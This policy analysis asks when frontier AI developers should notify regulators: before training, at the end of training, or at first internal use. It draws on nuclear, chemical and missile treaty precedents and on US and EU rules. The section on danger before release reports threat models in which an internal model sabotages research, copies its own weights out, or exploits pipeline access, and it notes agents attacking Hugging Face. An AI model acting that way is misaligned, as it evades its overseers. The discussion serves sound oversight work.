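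On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, in a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and France revealed the plant publicly four days later. Iran said that construction had started in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would operate in 2011. On those dates, if nuclear material had been due on 1 January 2011, the letter would have been more than nine months early under the original code, which would have set a deadline of 5 July 2010. Under the modified code, the letter would have been more than 20 months late even if Iran had decided to build the plant on the last day of 2007.

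Iran made two legal arguments, which covered different periods. It argued that it had returned to the old code in March 2007, so the old deadline applied to anything it decided to build after that. It also argued that the modified code had never bound it because Iran had not ratified it, which would excuse a decision made at any date. *Communication Dated 5 March 2014* (2014), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, describes Iran's earlier compliance as voluntary and its suspension as a response to Security Council resolutions that Iran considered illegal. South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* reports that an Iranian official called the code "merely a suggestion" in 2011.

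Acton answers the ratification argument well by pointing out that Iran's parliament hadn't ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran had since accepted other changes to them without asking parliament, including better safeguards at its Natanz enrichment plant. The IAEA concluded that even if Iran had decided to build Fordow in late 2007, as it claimed, it had failed to meet its obligations under the arrangements.

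It is less clear that Iran broke the safeguards agreement itself. In March 2009, six months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's legal adviser noted that the agreement's wording on design information is broad, and that the agency had accepted the old code as satisfying it for some 22 years. The adviser therefore found it difficult to call following the old code a breach of the agreement. According to Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, the lawyer Dan Joyner concluded that Subsidiary Arrangements may not be legally binding at all. Persbo thinks they are part of the agreement and that it would mean little without them, but still calls it debatable whether Iran complied.

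Crail's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that the IAEA's board voted 25 to 3, with six abstentions, to call on Iran to stop building the plant. The legal dispute over the modified code continued. In a 2024 statement that the IAEA circulated, Iran described the code as a voluntary measure under its 2015 nuclear deal and said it had stopped applying the code in February 2021. The European Union maintains that Iran can't suspend the code unilaterally.

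Much of this argument was possible because the deadline was in a subordinate document. An AI law can avoid the problem by stating the trigger in the statute and leaving only technical details to guidance.

#### Finding the date of a decision

The IAEA also had to work out when Iran had decided to build Fordow. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments told the agency that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. If that was right, Iran had probably missed the deadline before it returned to the old code, leaving only its ratification argument as a defence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* found renewed construction in an image from 17 June 2007, two weeks before the second half of that year began.

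But pictures of digging don't show what a tunnel is for. Iran said that Fordow was one of several emergency centres it had prepared in case of attack, and that it assigned the site to its atomic energy organisation only later. The institute agrees that Iran may have chosen an existing tunnel. The plant's layout was ambiguous too. Fordow was to have 16 groups of about 190 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), while each group at Natanz had 164. According to a diplomat quoted by Crail, Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the space, and cited this as proof that the tunnel wasn't originally designed for enrichment.

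To check Iran's account, the IAEA asked to see the project manager, the designers and the original drawings. A regulator investigating an AI company would need similar evidence, because a data centre, like a tunnel, can exist long before anyone decides what to do in it. The board's resolution (IAEA, 2009) also called on Iran to confirm that it hadn't decided to build any other undeclared facility. An AI regulator could ask companies every few months for similar confirmation about training runs.

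#### Notice without access

Iran also tried to use the reporting deadline to limit inspections. It argued that, under the old code, inspectors had no reason to check the design of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which was far from receiving nuclear material. The IAEA answered that Code 3.1 determines when a state must send design information, while the agency's right to verify that information continues throughout. An AI law needs the same separation between reporting and access, because otherwise a company could turn testers away on the grounds that its next report wasn't due.

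Early notice is of little use if nobody can follow it up. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. According to IAEA (2026), Iran replied in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable". Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that by November the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

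### Chemical weapons and the problem of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Since the same substance can be lawful or unlawful, the convention also requires states to declare certain facilities, including lawful ones.

The strictest rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention cover Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. A state that plans a small facility to make them for permitted purposes must declare it at least 180 days before operations begin. According to OPCW (2020), a document from the organisation that implements the convention, the declaration includes the precise location, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. Inspectors can compare these details with the building.

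Declarations for less dangerous chemicals are annual and can include forecasts. Under Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the convention's detailed rules, a plant site must be declared if it made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year or expects to in the next. An AI developer's yearly report could likewise list the large models it expects to train, which would give advance notice of some events that fall between reports.

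The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a weapons production facility avoids some of the difficulty that the IAEA had at Fordow. In the text published by Latvia's official gazette, Latvijas Vēstnesis, it covers equipment "designed, constructed or used" to make the relevant chemicals at any time since 1 January 1946. It therefore covers a plant that was used to make them even if the state originally built it for something else.

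The purpose test works badly for AI models. In chemistry, quantity is good evidence of purpose, because medical research doesn't require tonnes of nerve agent. Model weights have no comparable quantity, and the same file can help one customer repair software and another attack it. The convention also exempts some facilities that make a listed chemical only as an unavoidable by-product. The text from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention caps the by-product at 3% of total output and requires the facility to remain open to declaration and inspection. Dangerous abilities in frontier models are often by-products of general training, so a similar exemption for AI could cover most of the models that regulators worry about.

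### Missiles under New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each country had to notify the other as it produced and moved missiles, so the duty to report began at production and lasted for the missile's life. The treaty also provided for data exchanges twice a year and 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The notices kept the figures current between exchanges, and inspectors could compare the figures with what they found at a base.

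New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its notices had already broken down, because Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped complying with its verification rules, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer properly check whether it did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Russia later offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States let the treaty lapse without responding to the offer. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

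Notices of this kind suit chips better than model weights. A chip, like a missile, leaves its old site when it moves to a new one, whereas a company that sends weights to a partner keeps its own copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier, recording it in a registry and auditing the chain of custody. This would help a regulator find out who could train a frontier model, but not who had decided to do so.

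### Applying the three dates to a model

| Duty dated from | Older example | Equivalent for a model | Evidence of the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Modified Code 3.1 | The company commits to a training run | Minutes, budgets, contracts for chips and power |
| Construction | Keel-laying notices | The main training run starts | Computing logs and power use |
| First operation | Original Code 3.1 and Schedule 1 facilities, both counting backwards | Staff first use the model for real work | Internal access records |

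First operation is a worse starting date for a model than for a nuclear plant. An enrichment plant can't enrich anything until it runs, and inspectors who arrive before then can still install their equipment. A finished model is worth stealing even before the company starts using it. A notice due a set time before first use helps only if it arrives before training ends, and the company may want to use the model within days of finishing training.

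The decision to train a model comes earliest but is the hardest to date. Companies reserve chips, run small experiments and approve budgets before they start a large run, and they may cancel or enlarge the project along the way. The modified Code 3.1 partly solves this problem by starting the duty at the earlier of two official acts and then requiring updates. A law on models would have to name the acts just as specifically, because under a general duty to report "a decision to train", a company could claim that everything before the first day of training was provisional.

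National regulators have an advantage over the IAEA in establishing a starting date. The agency could only ask Iran for drawings and interviews, while a national law can require a company to keep dated records, let officials demand them and protect employees who report a false date. Arms control specialists increasingly see AI companies as powerful actors. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that frontier AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Unlike Iran, however, these companies operate under a government that can compel them to answer.

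The start of training leaves more physical evidence than a decision does, though most of it is ambiguous. Belfield expects the largest run possible by 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, so only a few companies could attempt one. Belfield describes a proposal to help distinguish training from a data centre's other work, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be working on an unreported training run. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing, but must know where the chips are. Belfield also accepts that the case for monitoring computing power would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train powerful models with far less computation.

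## Starting the clock before or during training

The IAEA moved its reporting deadline earlier, to the decision to build a nuclear plant, because the later deadline left inspectors too little time to prepare. By the same reasoning, the duty to disclose could start when a company plans to train an AI model, or when training passes a compute threshold.

Both triggers normally rely on compute, because it is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists. Belfield accepts that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but points out that people often learn of these only after a company has trained or even deployed a model. A company has to budget for compute, though, so it knows roughly how much it will use in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that a third party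 such as a cloud provider may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets.

### Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful dual-use models or showing an intent to do so. The companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, how they protected the training process and the weights, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities). The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

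The department began by sending out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. These confirmations are useful because a dated false statement is easier to punish than silence.

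The rule would have given three to six months' warning of runs that companies planned well ahead. But if a company had decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May, it wouldn't have had to report the run until 15 July, more than six weeks after a month-long run would have finished. The bureau could have closed this gap by requiring separate notice of any run that a company planned and started between two reports.

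Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what the rule might have achieved. This example assumes that the rule was in force and that training took at least a month and used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic gave staff wide access to an early version on 24 February 2026, so training would have started by late January. The run would almost certainly have appeared in the report due on 15 January, if not before. That date was 40 days before staff got access and 82 days before Anthropic published the system card. But officials would have learned only that a large run was planned or under way, not that the model would find zero-day vulnerabilities.

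The bureau also specified how to count operations. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which the bureau counted as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half the total and could train twice as long before it thought it had reached the threshold.

The proposal apparently never became a binding rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as unfinished, based on a copy from 15 November 2024. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The duty was easy to remove because it came from an executive order, which relied on a Korean War-era law about defence production. California still uses the 10^26 threshold, but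 a company there doesn't have to report a training run just because it exceeds that figure.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule is in force and uses a threshold ten times lower, the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online copy as amended to July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

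Article 52 therefore combines an event trigger with a knowledge trigger, and for a large run the knowledge trigger should come first. This is because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute in advance, according to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory text. The European Commission therefore asks for a compute estimate before the main run. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's life, in case the total rises.

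It is less clear how certain a company must be. Under the Commission's guidelines, notice may be due once a company can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold, which is a lower bar than knowing that it will. Suppose a company plans a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations but thinks there is a 60% chance that it will extend the run past 10^25. It should notify now under the guidelines' wording, but it could argue for waiting under the literal wording of the Act. Erben and colleagues discuss a third standard, "reasonable certainty", and want someone to clarify it.

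The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the company arrived at it. A company that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk has to send much more, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture and expected use of tools. So the Commission may learn less about a model whose developer accepts that it poses systemic risk than about one whose developer disputes this. It would make more sense to ask every company for its forecasts.

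The duty to notify is also tied more closely to compute than the other systemic-risk rules are. A model with sufficiently advanced capabilities counts as posing systemic risk even if it took less than 10^25 operations to train. But the Commission's view is that, for now, developers have to notify only when a model meets a compute threshold. On that reading, a company that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and found that it matched the best in the world would have to follow the other systemic-risk rules without having to notify. Article 52 could support a wider reading, since it refers to the capability condition as well as the compute figure.

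A company might also avoid giving early notice by saying that it doesn't intend to sell the model. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the EU market. Before training, a company may not have decided whether to release the model, so it could argue that it isn't yet a provider.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. There doesn't appear to be a public list yet, or a public record of any notification, so it's hard to judge whether companies notify the Commission before training starts. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That might explain why no older models are listed, but not why no newer ones are.

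### How much training happens before the notice arrives

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and assume that training achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. It reaches 10^25 operations in 2.9 days and 10^26 in 28.9 days.

Suppose the company reserves the chips for this run 60 days before training starts, then trains for 30 days, using a little over 10^26 operations. The table gives the last day, counted from the start of training, on which the company could report under a two-week clock.

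| What starts the clock | Day it happens | Last day to report | Share of the run already done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company reserves the chips | −60 | −46 | None |
| The company first estimates its compute, the day before training | −1 | 13 | 43% |
| The run passes 10^25 operations | 2.9 | 16.9 | 56% |
| The run passes 10^26 operations | 28.9 | 42.9 | All of it, 13 days earlier |

Starting the clock when the company reserves the chips gives a regulator at least six weeks to ask questions before training begins. If the clock starts at 10^26 operations instead, the notice can arrive after the company has finished the model and perhaps started using it.

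The late estimate is the most worrying row for the EU. Starting the clock when a company knows it will cross the threshold is supposed to give earlier notice than starting it at the crossing, but if the company makes its estimate just before training, the regulator gains only four days. The words "without delay" should make the notice come sooner, though a company can argue about what counts as delay. Erben and colleagues propose starting the duty to notify when a company commits resources to the run. This is a better date because the company has to sign contracts or allocate chips, and both leave records. A simpler fix would be to require notice at least a fixed number of days before training begins.

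A clock measured in days also gives less warning as clusters grow. With five times as many chips, the run would pass 10^25 operations in about 14 hours and 10^26 in under six days. In the two weeks after it crossed either threshold, the company could perform another 2.4 × 10^26 operations.

Order 14110 also required reports on large clusters, which gave the government a partial check on these dates. The bureau proposed to cover clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, if the network connecting the machines was fast enough. The cluster in the example has exactly that peak, so one more chip would make it reportable. An official who knew its size could calculate that it would need 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations even at 100% utilisation, and would have reason to question a company that claimed to have started such a run last week and already finished it.

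### What a company could report before training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before and during training "as appropriate". They also promised to be open about how they did this, and to give governments or other trusted bodies the details too sensitive to publish. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) turns these promises into a list of eight items a company could report before starting a training run.

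| Information | What it would help with | Who could receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected start and end dates | Governments and testers can plan their work | The public, if the benefit outweighs the commercial harm |
| Expected compute | Showing whether the run will cross a threshold | The same |
| Description of the training data, such as how much biological sequence data it includes | Spotting particular dangers | The same |
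| Expected capabilities, and whether they come near a risk threshold | Preparing for new risks | The same |
| How the company will watch for surprises during training | Checking that it can react in time | The public, without details that would help attackers |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the cluster | Detecting secret runs | Governments, where publication would increase risk |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Protecting the weights | The public learns whether security is adequate; governments get the details |
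| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Judging whether the tests are serious | The public |

Most items on the list are forecasts, but a regulator can compare them with each other. Belfield argues that the duration of the run, the compute, the amount of data and the expected capabilities should be roughly consistent. If a company reported the 100,000-chip cluster above and a 30-day run, but expected to use only 10^25 operations, that would be less than a tenth of what the cluster could do in that time at 40% utilisation. The regulator could then ask about the difference, which might have an innocent explanation, such as customers using the same chips.

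The item about testing probably offers the most benefit for the burden it imposes. A company that has promised outside testers eight weeks can't quietly cut this to five days when a competitor releases something, because anyone can compare the promise with the eventual system card. Early notice also helps the testers. Belfield points out that government AI safety institutes need staff free when training ends, and that some of the best studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, take longer than automated tests.

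The list makes the choice of recipient look more settled than it is. Belfield says that disclosing dates, compute, data and capabilities could harm companies commercially but benefit the public, and concludes that someone must weigh the two. Schools and job centres might benefit from knowing that a much stronger model is a few months away, but they don't need the exact start date. A company could publish the expected quarter and tell only the government the exact date.

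### From notice to approval

In the 2024 paper, Belfield treats prior notice as a first step toward stricter rules. Companies would first tell the government about planned training runs. As models became more dangerous, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case, the kind of structured argument required for nuclear power plants. Eventually each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Governments could enforce this by denying large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

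The best argument for intervening this early is that a model is very hard to get rid of once it exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a regime that bans training runs above a threshold. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which governments can hope to find, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. If a company said it had deleted every copy, other governments might have no way to confirm it.

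This is a strong case for telling someone before training ends, but it doesn't show that a regulator could decide well which runs to approve. Under Belfield's standard, a run shouldn't go ahead unless regulators are assured that the risks are low enough. Perhaps nobody can honestly give that assurance for a run larger than any before it. The regulator would then have to refuse nearly every frontier run or accept forecasts it has little reason to trust. It might do better to let the run start and require tests of a checkpoint while the company can still stop the run.

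Neither the EU nor the United States is close to an approval system. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so a company can notify the Commission and start training the same day. Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that US officials can't use order 14409 as authority for an approval system.

### Objections to an early clock

Compute is a loose guide to what a model can do, and it gets looser every year. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the low end, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, or about ten days on the example cluster. At the high end it would take 1.7 × 10^24, or about twelve hours. In a reply to a Commission consultation, FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation* went further and argued that compute is imprecise, hard to determine and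 an incentive for avoidance. (This objection was to the much lower threshold that defines a general-purpose model, but most of it carries over.)

An early trigger can tolerate a good deal of this error because it is used to decide which companies a regulator should question. Erben and colleagues recommend setting the compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly, instead of trying to make it track a fixed level of danger. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the company sends an unnecessary notice. Missing a small but dangerous model is much worse, and only a duty based on what models can do would catch it.

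A related problem is that much of a model's ability now comes from outside the main training run. Erben and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1, which improved its answers by using more computation at run time, and models that learn from data generated by other models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as theirs, recommends counting only the computation used in the main run, even though later fine-tuning can add significant capability. Erben and colleagues would instead start by counting all computation that directly changes the weights of the deployed model.

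The US proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but applied its threshold to a "training run". A company that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 5 × 10^25 in later training might have avoided the threshold by arguing that these were two runs, both below 10^26. The EU avoids this problem by counting the cumulative total. Run-time computation is harder to count, because a company may decide how much to use months after training. Counting the main run is probably enough for a notice before training, since a company can forecast that part best, and the rest should go in a later report.

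A company may also change its plans by cancelling a run, restarting it after a failure, or extending it because the results look good. A cancelled run does little harm beyond wasting some of the regulator's time, and under the US proposal the next quarterly report would have corrected the record. An extended run matters more. Suppose a company gives no notice because it plans to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26. On the example cluster this takes 27.5 days, and two more days of training would take it over the threshold. A duty based only on plans could miss this run, which is a good reason to keep the threshold crossing as a second trigger, as Article 52 does.

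The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* calls the EU's duties onerous because companies must continuously monitor their compute and assess when they have to notify. Belfield replies that companies already hold this information, since nobody starts such an expensive training run without planning it. The bureau's estimate supports Belfield. The bureau expected the survey under its proposed rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. The estimate may be too low, as official estimates of paperwork often are, but even ten times as many hours would cost little compared with running 100,000 chips for a month.

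The objection about commercial secrets is stronger. A competitor could use the dates and size of a training run to guess when a model will be released, how good it will be and what it cost. Reporting only to the government removes most of this risk. The bureau planned to keep companies' answers confidential under the defence production law, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Belfield adds that telling the government, as opposed to privately telling selected rivals, shouldn't cause problems under competition law.

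Confidentiality doesn't protect against theft, however. A file that lists where each company is training its next model, when the run will finish and how the company guards the weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Collecting less would reduce the risk. A notice before training could give the dates, the expected compute, the forecast capabilities and the testing plan. Officials could inspect the security arrangements at the company and leave the documents there.

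## The end of training and first use inside the company

A report sent before training consists mostly of forecasts. Once training ends, the company can test the model, and its staff may already be using it. Either the end of training or first internal use could trigger a report with real evidence, but both are harder to date than they seem.

### When is training complete?

The main reason to require a report at the end of training is that a model can be stolen before anyone uses it. A duty that starts at first use would not cover a model that a company has trained but not yet used. A regulator who is told at the end of training can check the security around the weights at about the time they become worth stealing.

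The main training run has a fairly clear end, but post-training can go on for weeks or months, and a company can keep training a model that customers already use. A developer that wanted to delay its report could always say it had more training to do.

Staff may also use a checkpoint before training ends. Anthropic has described Claude Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. They also quote OpenAI on using Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. If the duty to report began only when training finished, a model could do important work for months before the duty applied.

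Suppose a main run lasts from day 0 to day 90. On day 80, staff get approval to write code with a checkpoint, and they start at once. Post-training ends on day 150, and the company releases the model on day 165. The table shows how much the definition of "complete" matters if the company has two weeks to report.

| What counts as completion | Day it happens | Report due | Days of internal use by then |
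| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company approves a checkpoint for internal use | 80 | 94 | 14 |
| The main run ends | 90 | 104 | 24 |
| Post-training ends | 150 | 164 | 84 |

Under the last definition, the regulator would get the report one day before the public got the model.

The first definition is the best of these because approving a checkpoint is a deliberate act by people the company can name, and it leaves a record. The definition also works whether or not the company thinks training has finished. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows that a company can make approval a formal step.

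Researchers might start using a checkpoint without approval, so the duty should start at approval or at first use for real work, whichever is earlier. The modified Code 3.1 for nuclear plants also uses the earlier of two events. The rule should also cover models that nobody uses, for example by requiring a short notice two weeks after the main run ends. A company could delay this notice by extending the run, but that would be expensive because it would keep perhaps 100,000 chips busy.

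None of the main US or EU rules appears to use the end of training as a trigger. The EU's notification should already have happened by then, and the US state laws tie their duties to deployment, incidents and calendar deadlines.

### Why danger can come before release

METR recommends testing powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, because they can cause harm before release. A model could be stolen, employees could misuse it in secret, or an AI agent could pursue goals that nobody intended, and might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside hardware. Companies test cars and toys before selling them because the main risk is to the customer. METR argues that testing only before release doesn't work for powerful AI models, which can harm people who never use them.

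Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, an internal model may have access to the weights and the training pipeline, and could exploit that access to pursue its own goals. Apollo also worries that a few insiders with a highly capable model could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside knowing. It proposes regular reporting on internal models and some form of outside evaluation or oversight.

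When METR published its essay in January 2025, this was mostly a prediction, and the essay described no case of an internal model causing harm. The evidence is stronger now. In August 2026, OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. By then, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early tests had suggested that its next model might have critical cyber capabilities.

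These arguments support telling a regulator at or before first internal use. They don't settle which internal uses should count, and existing rules are weak on this point.

### Three gaps in four legal frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks treat internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. They found three gaps. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use, assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information to notice a problem.

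| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | What if the model changes? | What can the regulator learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, with an exception for systems built only for scientific research | The developer reassesses if it judges the change material | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports once a model is on the market |
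| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Summaries every three months, with no fixed test for updates in between | Summaries without the underlying test data; employees who report concerns have protection |
| RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers, but without the protection for employees |
| Senate bill | Partly; the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

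Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use depends on several definitions. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service "for own use", which suggests that internal deployment counts. But that phrase applies to systems, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, under which a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Since a model usually needs tools and connections before staff can use it for work, they think most internal models would be covered.

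This may be too confident, because Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim the exception for a model that only helps its researchers, though the claim would be weak if that research produces the next model it sells. Kwon and Casper write that for internal-only systems the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's processes, because the detailed report depends on placing the model on the market. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

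The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, even for internal models. But the penalty that matters most, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model left the company's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials knowing they should ask about it. New York's registration rule helps a little, because large developers must identify themselves and renew every two years, but a register of companies doesn't show which models they are using.

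The second gap is that assessments are fixed while the systems they cover keep changing. Suppose a company updates an internal model on each of 40 working days, and the model starts with a 10% success rate on some dangerous task. Each update multiplies that rate by 1.02, and each time the company reasonably decides that a 2% improvement isn't material. After 40 updates, the rate has grown by a factor of 1.02^40, or about 2.2, to 22%. A rule can avoid most of this problem by requiring the company to compare each version with the last one it reported, rather than with the previous day's version.

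Internal deployment may also have no single start date. Kwon and Casper describe a model that moves gradually from experiments to everyday work as staff find new uses for it and give it more permissions. This is a good objection to a trigger that depends on how much staff rely on a model. It is weaker against a trigger based on the first approval or the first real task, because each has a date even if the model's importance grows slowly afterwards.

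### "Extensively" and the quarterly summaries

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer's published framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the amount of computation or the importance of the work.

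It makes a big difference whether the test counts staff or measures computation. Suppose 100 engineers each use a model to process a million tokens (pieces of text, usually parts of words) a day. Together they reach a billion tokens in 10 days. A thousand copies of the model working as agents, each processing 100 tokens a second, reach a billion in under three hours. The engineers' use looks more extensive if the test counts staff, but if the threshold were a billion tokens, the agents would trigger the duty on their first day.

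Kwon and Casper discuss a computation limit of this kind. It would be hard to game and would cap how long a company could run a model before complying, but it might not track risk very well. A billion tokens used to translate documents pose less risk than a million used to rewrite security software. The alternative is a test based on how the model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work, or whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with fewer safeguards. This test tracks risk more closely but depends more on the company's own description. A law could use both tests and start the duty as soon as either is met.

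The closest thing in US law to a disclosure duty for internal use is the confidential risk summary that large developers send the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Summaries due every three months can be up to 92 days apart. If a company reports on 1 July and its staff start using a new model on 2 July, the next summary is due on 1 October, 91 days after they started. That is more than twice the six weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

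The wait could be longer if, on 1 October, the company argues that it isn't using the model extensively yet and so has no new assessment to summarise. If it first includes the model in the next summary, on 1 January, staff will have used it for 183 days. A company could get the same delay without arguing about the word "extensively" if it persuaded the state that six months was a reasonable schedule.

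OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, so a delay of 183 days could cover a model's whole period of internal use. That period may now be shorter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the example of GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before release, though OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Shorter periods make quarterly reports less useful as an early warning, but the reports still work as a check on models that a company keeps internal.

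### What companies could report

The state laws largely let developers decide what the summaries contain. Two guides from 2026 both suggest what to include and better timing.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists three questions for developers. Is the system riskier than anything the company has already released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its goals harder to check? If so, does the company's previous safety case still hold? And have three months passed since the last report?

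The company should send the regulator a full new safety case within 14 days of a change that seriously undermines the old one, or a shorter update if the change affects only part of the argument. The quarterly report is a backstop for small changes that add up. For the model that staff start using on 2 July, a report would be due by 16 July, 77 days earlier than under the quarterly schedule.

Fourteen days is a big improvement, but it is hard to see why a company needs that long for a planned deployment. The guide says a developer should argue that a model is safe to deploy internally. The developer should have that argument before staff start using the model, so it could send the regulator a copy the same day. The two weeks make more sense when something unexpected happens and the company has to investigate.

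The first question also has a weakness, because it compares a new system with what the same company has already released. A developer that has released a very risky model has a high baseline, and could use slightly less risky models internally without a new report. A regulator could fix this by setting the baseline itself.

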